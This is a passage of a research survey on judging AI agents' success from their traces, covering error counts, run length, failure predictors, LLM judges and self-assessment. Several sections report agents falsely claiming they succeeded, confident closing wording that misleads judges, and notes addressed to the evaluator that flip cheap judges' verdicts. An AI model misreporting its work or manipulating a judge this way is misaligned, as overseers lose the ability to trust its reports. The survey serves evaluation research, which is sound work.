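Errors are some evidence of failure, especially when they are concentrated in one kind of work. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two agents that attempted the same one-line repair with the same scaffold, taking 37 and 36 actions. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet made a single edit with no syntax errors and solved the task. The one using GPT-4 made 28 syntax errors and failed. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) also found that failed agents had higher error rates within particular stages of work, such as file editing, and notes that a total over the whole trace does not show which activity caused the errors.

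However, *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, concludes that its data do not show that late errors or repeated attempts explain most failures.

Error totals also mislead because longer runs have more chances to encounter an error. In the calculator experiment, every call was equally likely to be faulty, so agents that struggled encountered more faults because they made more calls. For Nemotron, runs with a fault were about 26 points less accurate than runs without one. Comparing runs by whether the first call was faulty, which was random, reduced the difference to 8.4 points. The other 18 points or so reflected which runs made many calls. Dividing errors by calls removes part of this distortion, but a struggling agent may also make worse calls.

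A scaffold can raise the error count by being stricter. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* proposes a method that checks every tool result and retries once when a result fails. This adds failures and retries to the log because it stops bad data from reaching the agent. The same paper reports that a short prompt allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. The agents avoided errors by abstaining, so a proxy that counts completed answers would score this change as a loss.

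A loop that ends at a step limit is better evidence. If the task requires an answer and the trace contains none, the run failed, and a script can count such runs exactly without labels. In the calculator experiment, Nemotron was correct in 83.1% of all runs but in 95.3% of those that produced an answer, so about three quarters of its failures were runs without an answer.

Even here, the cause may lie outside the agent. On the chemistry task with working tools, gpt-oss-20b scored 97% on the runs that the server handled properly. Counting every failed run against it would have lowered the score to 52%, but many of those runs ended because the server could not parse the model's tool calls. A developer comparing two versions has to separate these server failures from the agents' own failures. Otherwise, one version can look worse only because the server failed more often during its runs.

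### Run length and cost

Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs took 12.6% to 82.5% more steps, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern for all 19 of their agents, with differences of 14% to 112%. These findings compare failed runs with successful ones, so they don't establish that a version with shorter runs is doing better.

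The pattern reverses when different agents attempt the same task. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 63% of these tasks.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a thorough agent takes 30 steps on an easy task and 50 on a hard one, while a hasty agent takes 20 and 40. Both agents fail more often on hard tasks, so each agent's failures are longer on average than its successes. But on the same task, the thorough agent takes ten more steps and succeeds more often. A longer run can therefore reflect a harder task, which makes success less likely, or a more thorough agent, which makes it more likely.

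A developer who runs two versions on the same tasks is closer to the second comparison, which shows that shorter runs are not evidence of improvement. But it is no reason to prefer longer runs, because the agents in the study differed in both model and scaffold, and each attempted a task only once.

Run length also changes for reasons that have little to do with success. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 coding traces. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting tested increased its average number of actions from 24.2 to 43.4. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 12.8.

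They then took all 60 pairs of agents that shared a scaffold and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. For each pair they compared six log statistics: the number of actions, the share spent exploring the code, edits to the program, test runs, repeated failures, and actions after the last productive step. Every pair differed reliably on at least two statistics, and 58 of the 60 on at least three. As a control, they split a single agent's runs into two halves and compared them in the same way. The halves differed on three or more statistics in only 0.78% of cases. Log statistics can therefore change by a large and statistically reliable amount while the success rate barely changes.

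In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50). But these are correlations across 19 agents, many with different models, and one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing. The agents also kept the same habits on simple and complex repairs, so the habits are characteristic of the agent more than of the run. A prompt that forbids editing during the first ten steps would make a weak agent's traces resemble a strong agent's, even if it solved no more tasks.

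Cost is different because a developer may care about it for its own sake. If two versions succeed equally often, the cheaper one is better. The log records the cost exactly, but the developer needs other evidence that the versions succeed equally often.

### Difficult tasks or failing runs?

Researchers have combined such statistics into predictors of failure. They usually measure how well these work by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. Published AUROCs are often between 0.85 and 0.94.

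*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can reach this range without examining the run. In its example, an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run the failure rate of its task gives a risk of 0.1 to all attempts at the easy task and 0.9 to all attempts at the hard one. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it ranks 81 correctly and 1 wrongly, and the other 18 are ties, which count half. The AUROC is therefore 0.90 overall, but 0.5 within either task, because all ten attempts at a task have the same score.

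In general, the overall figure is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Here $A_{\text{within}}$ is computed on pairs of attempts by the same model at the same task, $A_{\text{cross}}$ is computed on all other pairs, and $w$ is the share of same-model, same-task pairs. In the runs Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, $w$ was below 0.07%, so the pooled figure hardly depends on how well the predictor distinguishes good from bad attempts by the same model at the same task. They measured $A_{\text{within}}$ and $A_{\text{cross}}$ separately, using features such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the variety of tools.

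| Runs and information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with Llama 3 models, first 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| SWE-agent with Llama 3 models, first 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder, 2 to 20 turns | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench (ten domains, 17 models), whole trace | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| SWE-agent runs, failure rate of the task only | 0.95 | 0.50 |

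Most of these tests used the early part of a run, to stop failing runs in time. The signal was stronger later in the run and for weaker agents, but even the whole trace gave only 0.59 on LiveClawBench. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) supports the same reading. Without using traces, it predicted success on coding tasks with an AUROC of 0.863 from features of the task, including its reference solution.

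When two versions of an agent run the same tasks, task difficulty cancels out. A comparison based on log statistics then depends on telling better attempts from worse ones at the same task, which is where these statistics are weakest.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentStop* (2026) reduce the computing needed to run a graded benchmark, but they do not replace the grader. *EarlyEval* uses classifiers to predict a run's outcome from its errors, tests, repetitions and text, and stops the run once the outcome looks clear. On SWE-bench Verified, this reproduced the ranking of 16 agents with a rank correlation of 0.991. However, the classifiers were trained on other agents' labeled runs on the same tasks, and some of their features came from the reference solutions. Only about 35% of the runs were stopped early, so most of the results behind the ranking were official grades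 from completed runs. *AgentStop*, which covers web-based question answering as well as coding, also trains its predictor on labeled runs.

### The agent's claim that it succeeded

The agent's closing claim is the signal most relevant to the developer's question, because it is about the whole task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measures how often this claim is false. Its main data are 9,876 traces from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which agents from eight model families handled simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The benchmark's grader had marked 1,730 of these runs as failures.

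Text patterns then sorted the failed runs by their last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" or "all set" counted as claims of success, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" as admissions of failure. A failed run with only a claim was labeled a false success, one with only an admission an honest failure, and one with both or neither ambiguous. In a human check of 200 false successes and honest failures, the human labels matched the pattern labels on 91.5%, with a kappa of 0.86.

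| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of the failures. False successes made up about 10% of all runs in the airline and retail domains and 0.4% in telecom. The label applies to the run as a whole, not to each statement in it. An agent that refunded €240 where the policy allowed €210 would count as a false success even though its statement "your refund has been processed" was true.

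In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the device and check its state, so a false claim is easier to expose. This may explain telecom's 3% rate, and if so, it favours designs in which someone other than the agent can check the result. But the paper treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom was the only domain of this kind, it had just 15 false successes, and its troubleshooting tasks differ from bookings and returns in other ways. The low rate is probably not an artefact of the text patterns, since even if every ambiguous case were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the airline's.

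The false-positive rate $f$ of an agent's closing claim is the share of its failures that it reports as successes. This rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Suppose two agents with these rates both failed on 20% of tasks and always claimed success when they had succeeded. Judged by their claims, the agent with the higher $f$ would appear to succeed on 13 percentage points more of the tasks.

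Scaffolds alone can produce such a difference. The paper also covers AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, where the agent ends a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four scaffolds in the public data wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs they ended, so their status showed only that the run had finished.

The other two scaffolds did sometimes admit failure. They produced the study's 1,879 AppWorld traces, all from failed runs with an explicit status. In 1,425 of them (75.8%), the agent had reported success. The paper's counts imply that, of all the runs that ended with a status, 82% were reported as successes and 24% were successful. They also imply that every run marked "fail" had failed, so only the admissions of failure were reliable. In the terms used for proxies in general, $s$ was 1 and $f$ was 0.76. With $s - f = 0.24$, comparing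 two versions by their claims would take roughly 17 times as many runs as with gold labels, even if $f$ were the same for both. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and current agents may well do better.

### Why closing language misled the judges

LLM judges separated false successes from true ones poorly, even when they read the whole trace. The study tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) with five prompts each on 295 traces from τ²-bench. The highest AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving it the task's full specification instead, including the expected actions, produced 0.63.

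When the judges had to separate false successes from honest failures, their AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because they preferred confident endings to admissions of failure. A small experiment suggests that the wording is a cause. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures as confident reports of success and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

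The agent's closing language explains only part of the judges' difficulty. Removing the final message raised the AUROC of four of the five judges, but by less than 0.08, and most of the difficulty remained. Earlier messages may contain similar assurances, and a judge that sees only tool calls still has to work out which changes the task required.

In the AppWorld test, the judges saw only the sequence of calls and had to say whether the agent had completed its task. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.54. But the test set consisted of 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, with no successful runs, so the right answer was always "no". A perfect judge that gave this answer with equal confidence for every run would score 0.5. The result shows that the judges could not tell a false claim of success from an honest failure by the calls alone, but it does not measure whether they can tell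 failure from success.

### Detectors trained on labels

Simple text classifiers did much better than the judges. They learned which words and word pairs distinguish false successes from true ones, and reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks absent from their training. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs a classifier ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. On AppWorld, the classifiers used the sequence of calls and reached 0.95, but this figure too measures how well they separate false claims from honest failures.

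These detectors need labels because they learn from the grader's verdicts, and what they learn is partly specific to a domain. When a classifier trained on airline conversations judged retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to between 0.79 and 0.83. A company with a few hundred graded runs could use such a detector to decide which traces people should read first.

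Using the detector to choose between scaffolds is riskier. The confident rewriting that changed the judges' verdicts also changed the detector's verdicts on 10 of 50 runs, although the agents had done the same work. A scaffold edit that changes only the closing message could therefore shift the detector's scores.

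## How well can a language model judge success by reading the trace?

An LLM judge can find mistakes that a script would miss, such as a refund that ignores a cancellation fee recorded earlier in the trace. But its verdict is only a prediction of the true outcome, and its accuracy depends on the model, what the developer gives it to read, and which failures it has to recognise.

### How developers build a judge

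A developer prompts a language model with the task, some record of the run and a definition of success, and asks for a verdict. In the refund case, if the record includes only the closing message, the model has only the agent's claim that it paid €240. Adding the tool calls lets the model detect the timeout before the repeated payment. It may also need the airline's written policy to determine that a fee applied.

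Browser agents produce a screenshot at every step, so developers usually shorten the record. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this. One gives the judge the agent's thoughts and actions and the final screen, either as an image or as a caption. In another, a model first summarises how the page changed at each step. The paper's own, simpler design adds either the final screenshot or the final accessibility tree (a text outline of the page's structure) to the prompt.

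A judge's simplest output is a yes-or-no verdict, and the agent's score is then the share of its runs that pass. Some judges give a rating instead, and the developer chooses the cut-off for passing. One judge in AgentRewardBench rates runs from 1 to 5 and passes those with at least 4. A higher cut-off lowers the false-positive rate but also the sensitivity.

A checklist divides the task into criteria that the judge assesses separately. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several applications, passes a run only if it meets every criterion. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) has the judge decide, for each step, which subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether it made progress. A failed run can therefore receive partial credit for the parts that worked.

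A judge can also compare two runs and choose the better one. The agent's score is then its win rate. Suppose a perfect judge compares A and B on the same tasks and gives each half a win when both succeed or both fail. A's win rate is

$$W = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_A - p_B}{2}$$

so a true lead of 5 points produces a win rate of only 52.5%. In practice judges also choose between two successful runs, on tidiness or tone, and a win rate above one half then no longer has to mean a higher success rate.

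Comparisons also depend on which run the judge reads first. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for a fixed question without writing text. Swapping the order of two written answers changed 7.7% to 12.9% of the strongest models' verdicts and 38.6% of a small model's. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results.

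### Web agents in 2025

AgentRewardBench (Lù et al.) contains 1,302 traces from agents built on four models and run on five web-task benchmarks. Experts reviewed each trace and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated the same actions. Two annotators who labeled the same subset agreed on success in 89.3% of cases, which suggests how clear-cut the question is. Lù and colleagues then compared the verdicts of 12 LLM judges and the benchmarks' official rule-based graders with the experts' labels.

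Their main measure was precision, the share of runs marked successful that had actually succeeded. Recall is another name for sensitivity. The table covers three of the judges and the official rules.

| Tasks | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | NNetNav (Llama 3.3) | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (open web) | 77.8% | 87.5% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 63.0% | 61.0% | 54.5% | 85.2% |
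| WebArena (shops, forums, maps) | 70.2% | 69.3% | 54.3% | 79.0% |
| WorkArena (simple office tasks) | 94.6% | 85.0% | 77.3% | 100% |
| WorkArena++ (longer office tasks) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 43.2% | 83.3% |
| All, precision | 69.8% | 68.8% | 52.5% | 83.8% |
| All, recall | 83.1% | 81.6% | 82.4% | 55.9% |

No judge was best on every set of tasks, and none reached 70% precision overall, so more than 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful had failed. The official rules made the opposite error, marking some successful runs as failures. For example, an agent was asked for the national park nearest to Maine's largest city and answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia. The rule marked the answer wrong because it accepted only the park's name.

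Precision and recall together show whether a grader overcounts. Both have the number of correct passes on top, but precision divides it by all passes and recall by all true successes. Dividing one by the other therefore gives the ratio of the apparent success rate $q$ to the true one:

$$\frac{q}{p} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

For the GPT-4o judge this is 83.1/69.8, so it passed about 19% more runs than the experts. The rules passed about a third fewer.

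Although the GPT-4o judge overcounts successes on WebArena, it separates them from failures better than the rules do. The published rates imply that the judge passed 89% of the successes and 24% of the failures, while the rules passed 54% and 9%. The difference $s - f$ is about 0.65 for the judge and 0.45 for the rules, so if each method's error rates were the same for every agent, the judge would need fewer runs to detect a given improvement.

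However, the judge's error rates differed between agents. The experts put the success rate on WebArena at 42.3% for the GPT-4o agent and 33.3% for the Qwen2.5-VL agent. The judge overestimated GPT-4o's rate by 8 points and Qwen's by 19, so it scored Qwen higher, at 52.6% against 50.0%. Qwen also scored higher under the official rules.

Many of the judge's errors came from accepting the agent's account of its own work. In one case, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The Qwen agent opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it was the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, agreed. In another case, the agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

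An experiment with GPT-4o mini as the judge supports this. The judge's precision was 60.7% when it saw only the agent's actions and reasoning, 64.5% when it also saw a screenshot of the final page, and 62.1% when it saw both the screenshot and the accessibility tree. Most of its performance came from the agent's actions and reasoning, which are the part of the trace that a prompt edit can most easily change.

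### Measurements with 2026 models

These judges are now old. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of newer ones, covering 27 judges on 1,019 traces of agents using websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three annotators labeled each trace independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges were still too lenient. They accepted runs in which the agent had wrongly declared the task complete far more often than they rejected good ones. Sun and colleagues considered a few judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, accurate enough to trust but too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training requires.

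On a subset of 284 hard traces, the average judge was right 52% of the time, which is close to guessing, and the best was right less than 70% of the time. Human annotators had initially disagreed on most of these traces, so the results are a poor guide to the accuracy a developer should expect on ordinary runs.

Other recent judges are too strict. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, GPT-5.6 Terra never passed a task that human graders had marked as failed, but it failed 5 of the 20 they had marked as passed. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of tool use with images, the judge failed 12 of 44 successful runs and passed 2 of 56 failed ones.

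Some LLM judges are lenient and others are strict, so a correction worked out for one judge may have the wrong sign for another. Strictness also shrinks the measured difference between agents. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the judge ranked the two agents in the same order as people did, but put them 20.4 points apart instead of 28.9.

A developer can also let the judge search the trace with tools instead of reading it in one prompt, but this doesn't help every model. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long computer-use tasks, it raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) from 68.6% to 80.9%, but lowered that of the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B from 77.6% to 70.4%.

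### Satisfied customers and completed tasks

Companies often compare customer-service agents by having each one talk to simulated customers and asking an LLM judge to score the conversations. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested this practice on 25 agents built from six providers' models. The agents held about 3,700 conversations on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, whose grader supplied the true outcomes.

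There were two judging prompts. The policy-aware judge read the whole transcript, including the tool calls and the customer's goal. It scored the service from 1 to 7, giving most weight to whether the agent followed policy, then to whether it resolved the task. The blind judge played the customer. It saw only the messages a customer would see and rated how the conversation felt.

About 40% of all conversations had failed, compared with 20% of those that the policy-aware judge scored 5 or higher. That judge's AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.73. The blind judge's AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

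Human ratings of satisfaction were no more informative. Three people rated 150 conversations, again without seeing the tool calls. They were satisfied with 40, of which 23 (57.5%) had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. Their instructions told them to rate the experience and warned that a pleasant agent might not solve the problem, so this is not evidence that people are bad at recognising success. But it does undermine the common practice of validating a judge by its agreement with human ratings. Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced the panel's satisfaction ratings closely, with a rank correlation of 0.85, and a developer who relied on that agreement would have validated the judge on satisfaction instead of success.

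Judging success can be hard even with the full transcript. In one failed run, a customer wanted all his pending T-shirt orders changed to the same purple shirt. The agent verified his identity, made 12 of the 13 required tool calls correctly and reported that everything was done. Both judges gave it 7 out of 7, even though it had left one order unchanged.

#### Ranking whole agents

The policy-aware judge did much better when its judgments were averaged over many conversations. Its ranking of the 25 agents had a rank correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by true success. But the agents' success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, and a developer seldom has to choose between two versions that far apart. For pairs at least 10 percentage points apart, the judge ranked the worse agent higher less than 1% of the time. For closer pairs, it did so 31% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

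Part of that 31% comes from noise in the agents' measured success rates. Each rate had a standard error of 3 to 6 points, so the official order of two close agents is itself uncertain. Bodhwani and colleagues also found that averaging four judges left the error rate at exactly 31%, because the judges tended to get the same pairs wrong. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were within the sampling noise cut the error rate to about 15%, but left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

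The blind judge could not tell a good conversation from a bad one, yet it too ranked widely separated agents correctly about 90% of the time. Stronger models tend to be both more pleasant and more successful, so pleasantness can stand in for success when the models differ a lot. Changes to a single agent can break this link, as happened when Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately impaired an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

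| | Standard version | Version cut off after six steps |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 67% | 0% |
| Policy-aware judge (1–7) | 4.08 | 2.70 |
| Blind judge (1–7) | 4.62 | 4.87 |
| Human satisfaction (1–7) | 4.15 | 4.64 |

The blind judge slightly preferred the version that never completed a task. The step limit stopped the conversation before the agent could act, but the individual messages still read as helpful. A script that checks whether the conversation ended normally would have caught this fault without a judge, but only 3.5% of failures in the main comparison were of this kind.

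### Why published accuracies differ so widely

Papers that use LLM judges commonly report accuracies well over 90%. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), for instance, reports that GPT-4.1 mini agreed with people on 48 of 50 answers. But 43 of the 50 answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with people on 43. To make several results comparable, the table gives rates calculated from the published figures.

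| Judge and runs | True success rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner verdict | $s$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, WebArena | 38% | 81% | 62% | 89% | 24% |
| GPT-4o, WorkArena++ | 15% | 89% | 85% | 56% | 6% |
| Policy-aware judge, *GAUGE* | 60% | 64% | 60% | 53% | 20% |
| *MM-ToolSandBox* | 44% | 86% | 56% | 73% | 4% |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (tasks, three attempts each) | 25% | 94% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
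| *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* | 14% | 96% | 86% | 86% | 2% |

The first two rows show the same judge on WebArena and WorkArena++. Its $s - f$ falls from 0.65 on WebArena to 0.50 on WorkArena++, but its accuracy rises because most WorkArena++ runs fail and the judge rejects most runs. Its precision falls from 70% to 63%, even though it passes a much smaller share of the failures. When successes are rare, even a few wrong passes make up a large part of all passes. Neither accuracy nor precision can therefore be assumed to hold for an agent with a different success rate. Test sets with about as many successes as failures reduce the problem, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) assembled one with 492 successes and 439 failures.

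Judges also differ in the information they get. GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and only had to compare against it. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gives its judge notes on each task's subgoals and reports a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 with a human rater, though it counts ambiguous cases as agreement. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on users' personal preferences, scores runs against a list of criteria and reports 97% agreement per task. These figures are useful to someone who can write such notes or criteria for every task, but they are weak evidence of how well a judge would do with only a customer's request and a log.

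A judge's accuracy also depends on which runs it has to tell apart. A run that crashed is easy to separate from one that succeeded. The study of false successes described earlier removed the easy cases and found an AUROC of at most 0.64. The results in *EVIDENT* (2026) seem better, but its judges had a different task. They assessed whether the evidence in a run satisfied a set of required checks. Three judges sorted 126 runs into four outcomes, including "hallucinated success", with 88% to 92% accuracy. They did worse when the evidence was visual, such as an icon or a layout.

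The same judging prompt can produce a different error rate on another group of agents. In the main comparison of *GAUGE*, the policy-aware judge passed about 20% of failures. With the same prompt and cut-off, Claude Opus 4.8 passed about 35% of failures in the sample rated by the human panel, which included the deliberately impaired agents. Sensitivity was just over 50% in both. For a developer comparing two versions, such a shift in $f$ is more worrying than a low but constant accuracy.

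The labels also contain errors. Annotators in the mobile-agent benchmark agreed on success in 88.4% of pairwise comparisons before discussing their differences. A judge that scores 95% against the agreed labels may be matching the annotators' conventions as well as the facts.

### Reading a second model's token probabilities

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). These probabilities can show doubt that doesn't appear in the text, but the companies that sell the strongest models mostly don't release the probabilities. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) uses a second, open model instead. This model reads what the agent read, the tool's specification and the agent's proposed call, then scores the call in up to four ways.

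The most direct is to ask whether the call is correct and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$v = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

Another method, teacher forcing, feeds the agent's exact call to the second model and records the probability that model assigns to each value. In the refund case, a card ending in 1881 should get a low probability just after a lookup that returned 1818.

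Some values are probable whatever the customer asked for, so a third score subtracts the log-probability that the value $a$ would have without the request $r$, given the rest of the context $c$:

$$\log P(a \mid c, r) - \log P(a \mid c)$$

If the booking reference has a probability of 0.9 with the request and 0.001 without it, its score is about 6.8. The currency "EUR" scores only 0.03 because the request barely changes its probability, from 0.95 to 0.98. The fourth method compares the probability of the tool the agent chose with the probabilities of similar tools.

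The paper's best result is on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps. The yes-or-no score from Qwen3-32B reached an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.788 for the agent's own stated confidence. The score also beat a predictor based only on trace length, while the agent's stated confidence did not. With another agent from the same family, the score was hardly better than the agent's confidence, at 0.919 compared with 0.914. The advantage was largest where the agent's confidence was a poor predictor of success. On one set of hard programming problems, the score from a larger open model reached 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's confidence.

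The second model's probabilities were also more informative than its stated confidence. When Zhao and colleagues had the same Qwen model state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the AUROC was 0.09 to 0.18 lower on five of six datasets. A developer with an open judge can use its probabilities instead with almost no extra computation.

The signal fails in several situations:

- When the user had left out a required piece of information, the yes-or-no score fell to 0.517, and teacher forcing reached only 0.573.
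- On some data, a higher teacher-forcing score meant that the call was more likely to be wrong, because the usual-looking call was the mistaken one. Zhao and colleagues use labels to find out which way the score points, so the method needs no training but is not free of labels.
- A call that the agent never made has no probability to read. On τ²-bench many failures are omissions, like the T-shirt order that the agent left unchanged, and the paper excludes the benchmark from its main results for lack of a reliable label for each call.
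- On AppWorld's harder test set, combining the scores of single steps into one score per task gave an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.47. Trace length alone gave 0.61.

The last failure matters most for comparing scaffolds, because that comparison requires a score for the whole run. The figures of 0.894 and 0.47 do not conflict, since they come from different scores and different tasks, but doing well on the first does not guarantee doing well on the second.

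An improvement after adding a confidence signal does not prove that the signal is valid. On the same test set, showing the agent its confidence score after each step raised its success rate from 59.5% to 73.1%, but showing it a random number raised the rate almost as much, to 72.7%. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, by contrast, the real score raised the success rate from 39.9% to 51.8%, while the random number raised it only to 44.0%.

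### Length, confident wording and the judge's own family

Most evidence that judges favour length comes from written answers. Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without extended reasoning lost 11.3 points of accuracy when the worse of two answers was the more elaborate one, while the decision models lost between 12.9 and 33.1 points. It is less clear whether judges favour long agent traces in the same way. The false-success study found signs of this bias in tasks without a closing message, but the AppWorld result shows that a judge's score can reflect more than length. Failed runs in *OSReward* were also much longer than successful ones, so a judge that preferred long traces would wrongly pass many of them. Sun and colleagues suggest that long traces are also harder to verify.

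The evidence that confident wording misleads judges is stronger. It includes the failed runs that judges passed in AgentRewardBench and *OSReward*, and the earlier experiment in which rewriting an admission of failure as a claim of success changed the verdicts. The strict judges of 2026 are evidence that a model can resist such claims, but they also reject good work.

Strong judges also resist cruder attempts to influence them. Subramanian took the worse of two answers and added a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed at most 2.3% of the correct verdicts from GPT-5.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 77.3% for a small Qwen model and 0 to 49% for the decision models. A cheap judge can be accurate on ordinary text and still be easy to manipulate, which matters if an automatic search can write anything that raises the score. Even a frontier judge that ignores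 an obvious instruction may still accept a false report as true.

A judge may also prefer the output of its own model family. In *GAUGE*, Claude Opus 4.8 generally gave higher scores than GPT-5.5, and the gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for the others, on a scale of 1 to 7. Bodhwani and colleagues interpret this as Claude favouring its own family, but the same result could occur if GPT-5.5 was too harsh on Claude agents. Opus 4.8 still put three OpenAI agents at the top of its ranking, above a Claude agent that had the highest true success rate of any agent.

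*TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from the traces of deployed agents, measured each judge's preference for its own responses. GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own by 0.22 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no preference (−0.01). GPT-5.6 Sol ranked fifth with or without the GPT judge on the panel. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), replacing GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge lowered the scores but did not change the order of three agents. Under the new judge, Claude Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 grew from 3.2 to 4.6 points when the agents had written instructions for the task, and shrank from 5.3 to 2.1 points when they had none.

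These results suggest that some judges favor models from their own family, but usually by too little to change the ranking of agents that are far apart. The preference should largely cancel out when the agents being compared are two scaffolds running the same model. When the change under test is a new model, the preference could decide a close comparison, and scoring the same traces with a judge from another provider is a cheap way to check.

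## Can an agent check its own work, or write the tests for it?

Instead of using a separate judge, a developer can have the agent check its own work. The agent can reread its work, state how likely it is to have succeeded, or write tests and run them. Rereading adds no facts about the outside world, though the agent may notice something it had overlooked. A stated probability turns the same information into a number, which is easy to average over many runs. Only running a test adds information from outside the model, because the computer determines what the program returns. Even then, the agent decides what to run and which answer counts as correct.

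Self-written tests, notes on failed attempts, and self-review all predate today's agents. CodeT (2022) sampled many programs and many tests from one model and preferred large groups of programs that passed the same tests. Reflexion (2023) had an agent write notes on a failed attempt and read them before trying again. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models did not reason better when they corrected themselves without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse (cited in Park and Choi, 2026, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*). Newer models write much better tests, but they are still poor at estimating whether they have succeeded.

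### How well agents estimate their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 software tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A fresh copy of the same model then estimated the probability of success, either from the task alone or after reading the finished patch (the changes to the code). The fresh copy could read files but not run anything.

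| Model | True success rate | Average estimate after reading the patch | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after | AUROC after, when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The models overestimated their success by 34 to 55 points, and the one with the lowest success rate gave the highest estimates. A developer who compared these agents by average stated confidence would have picked the worst one.

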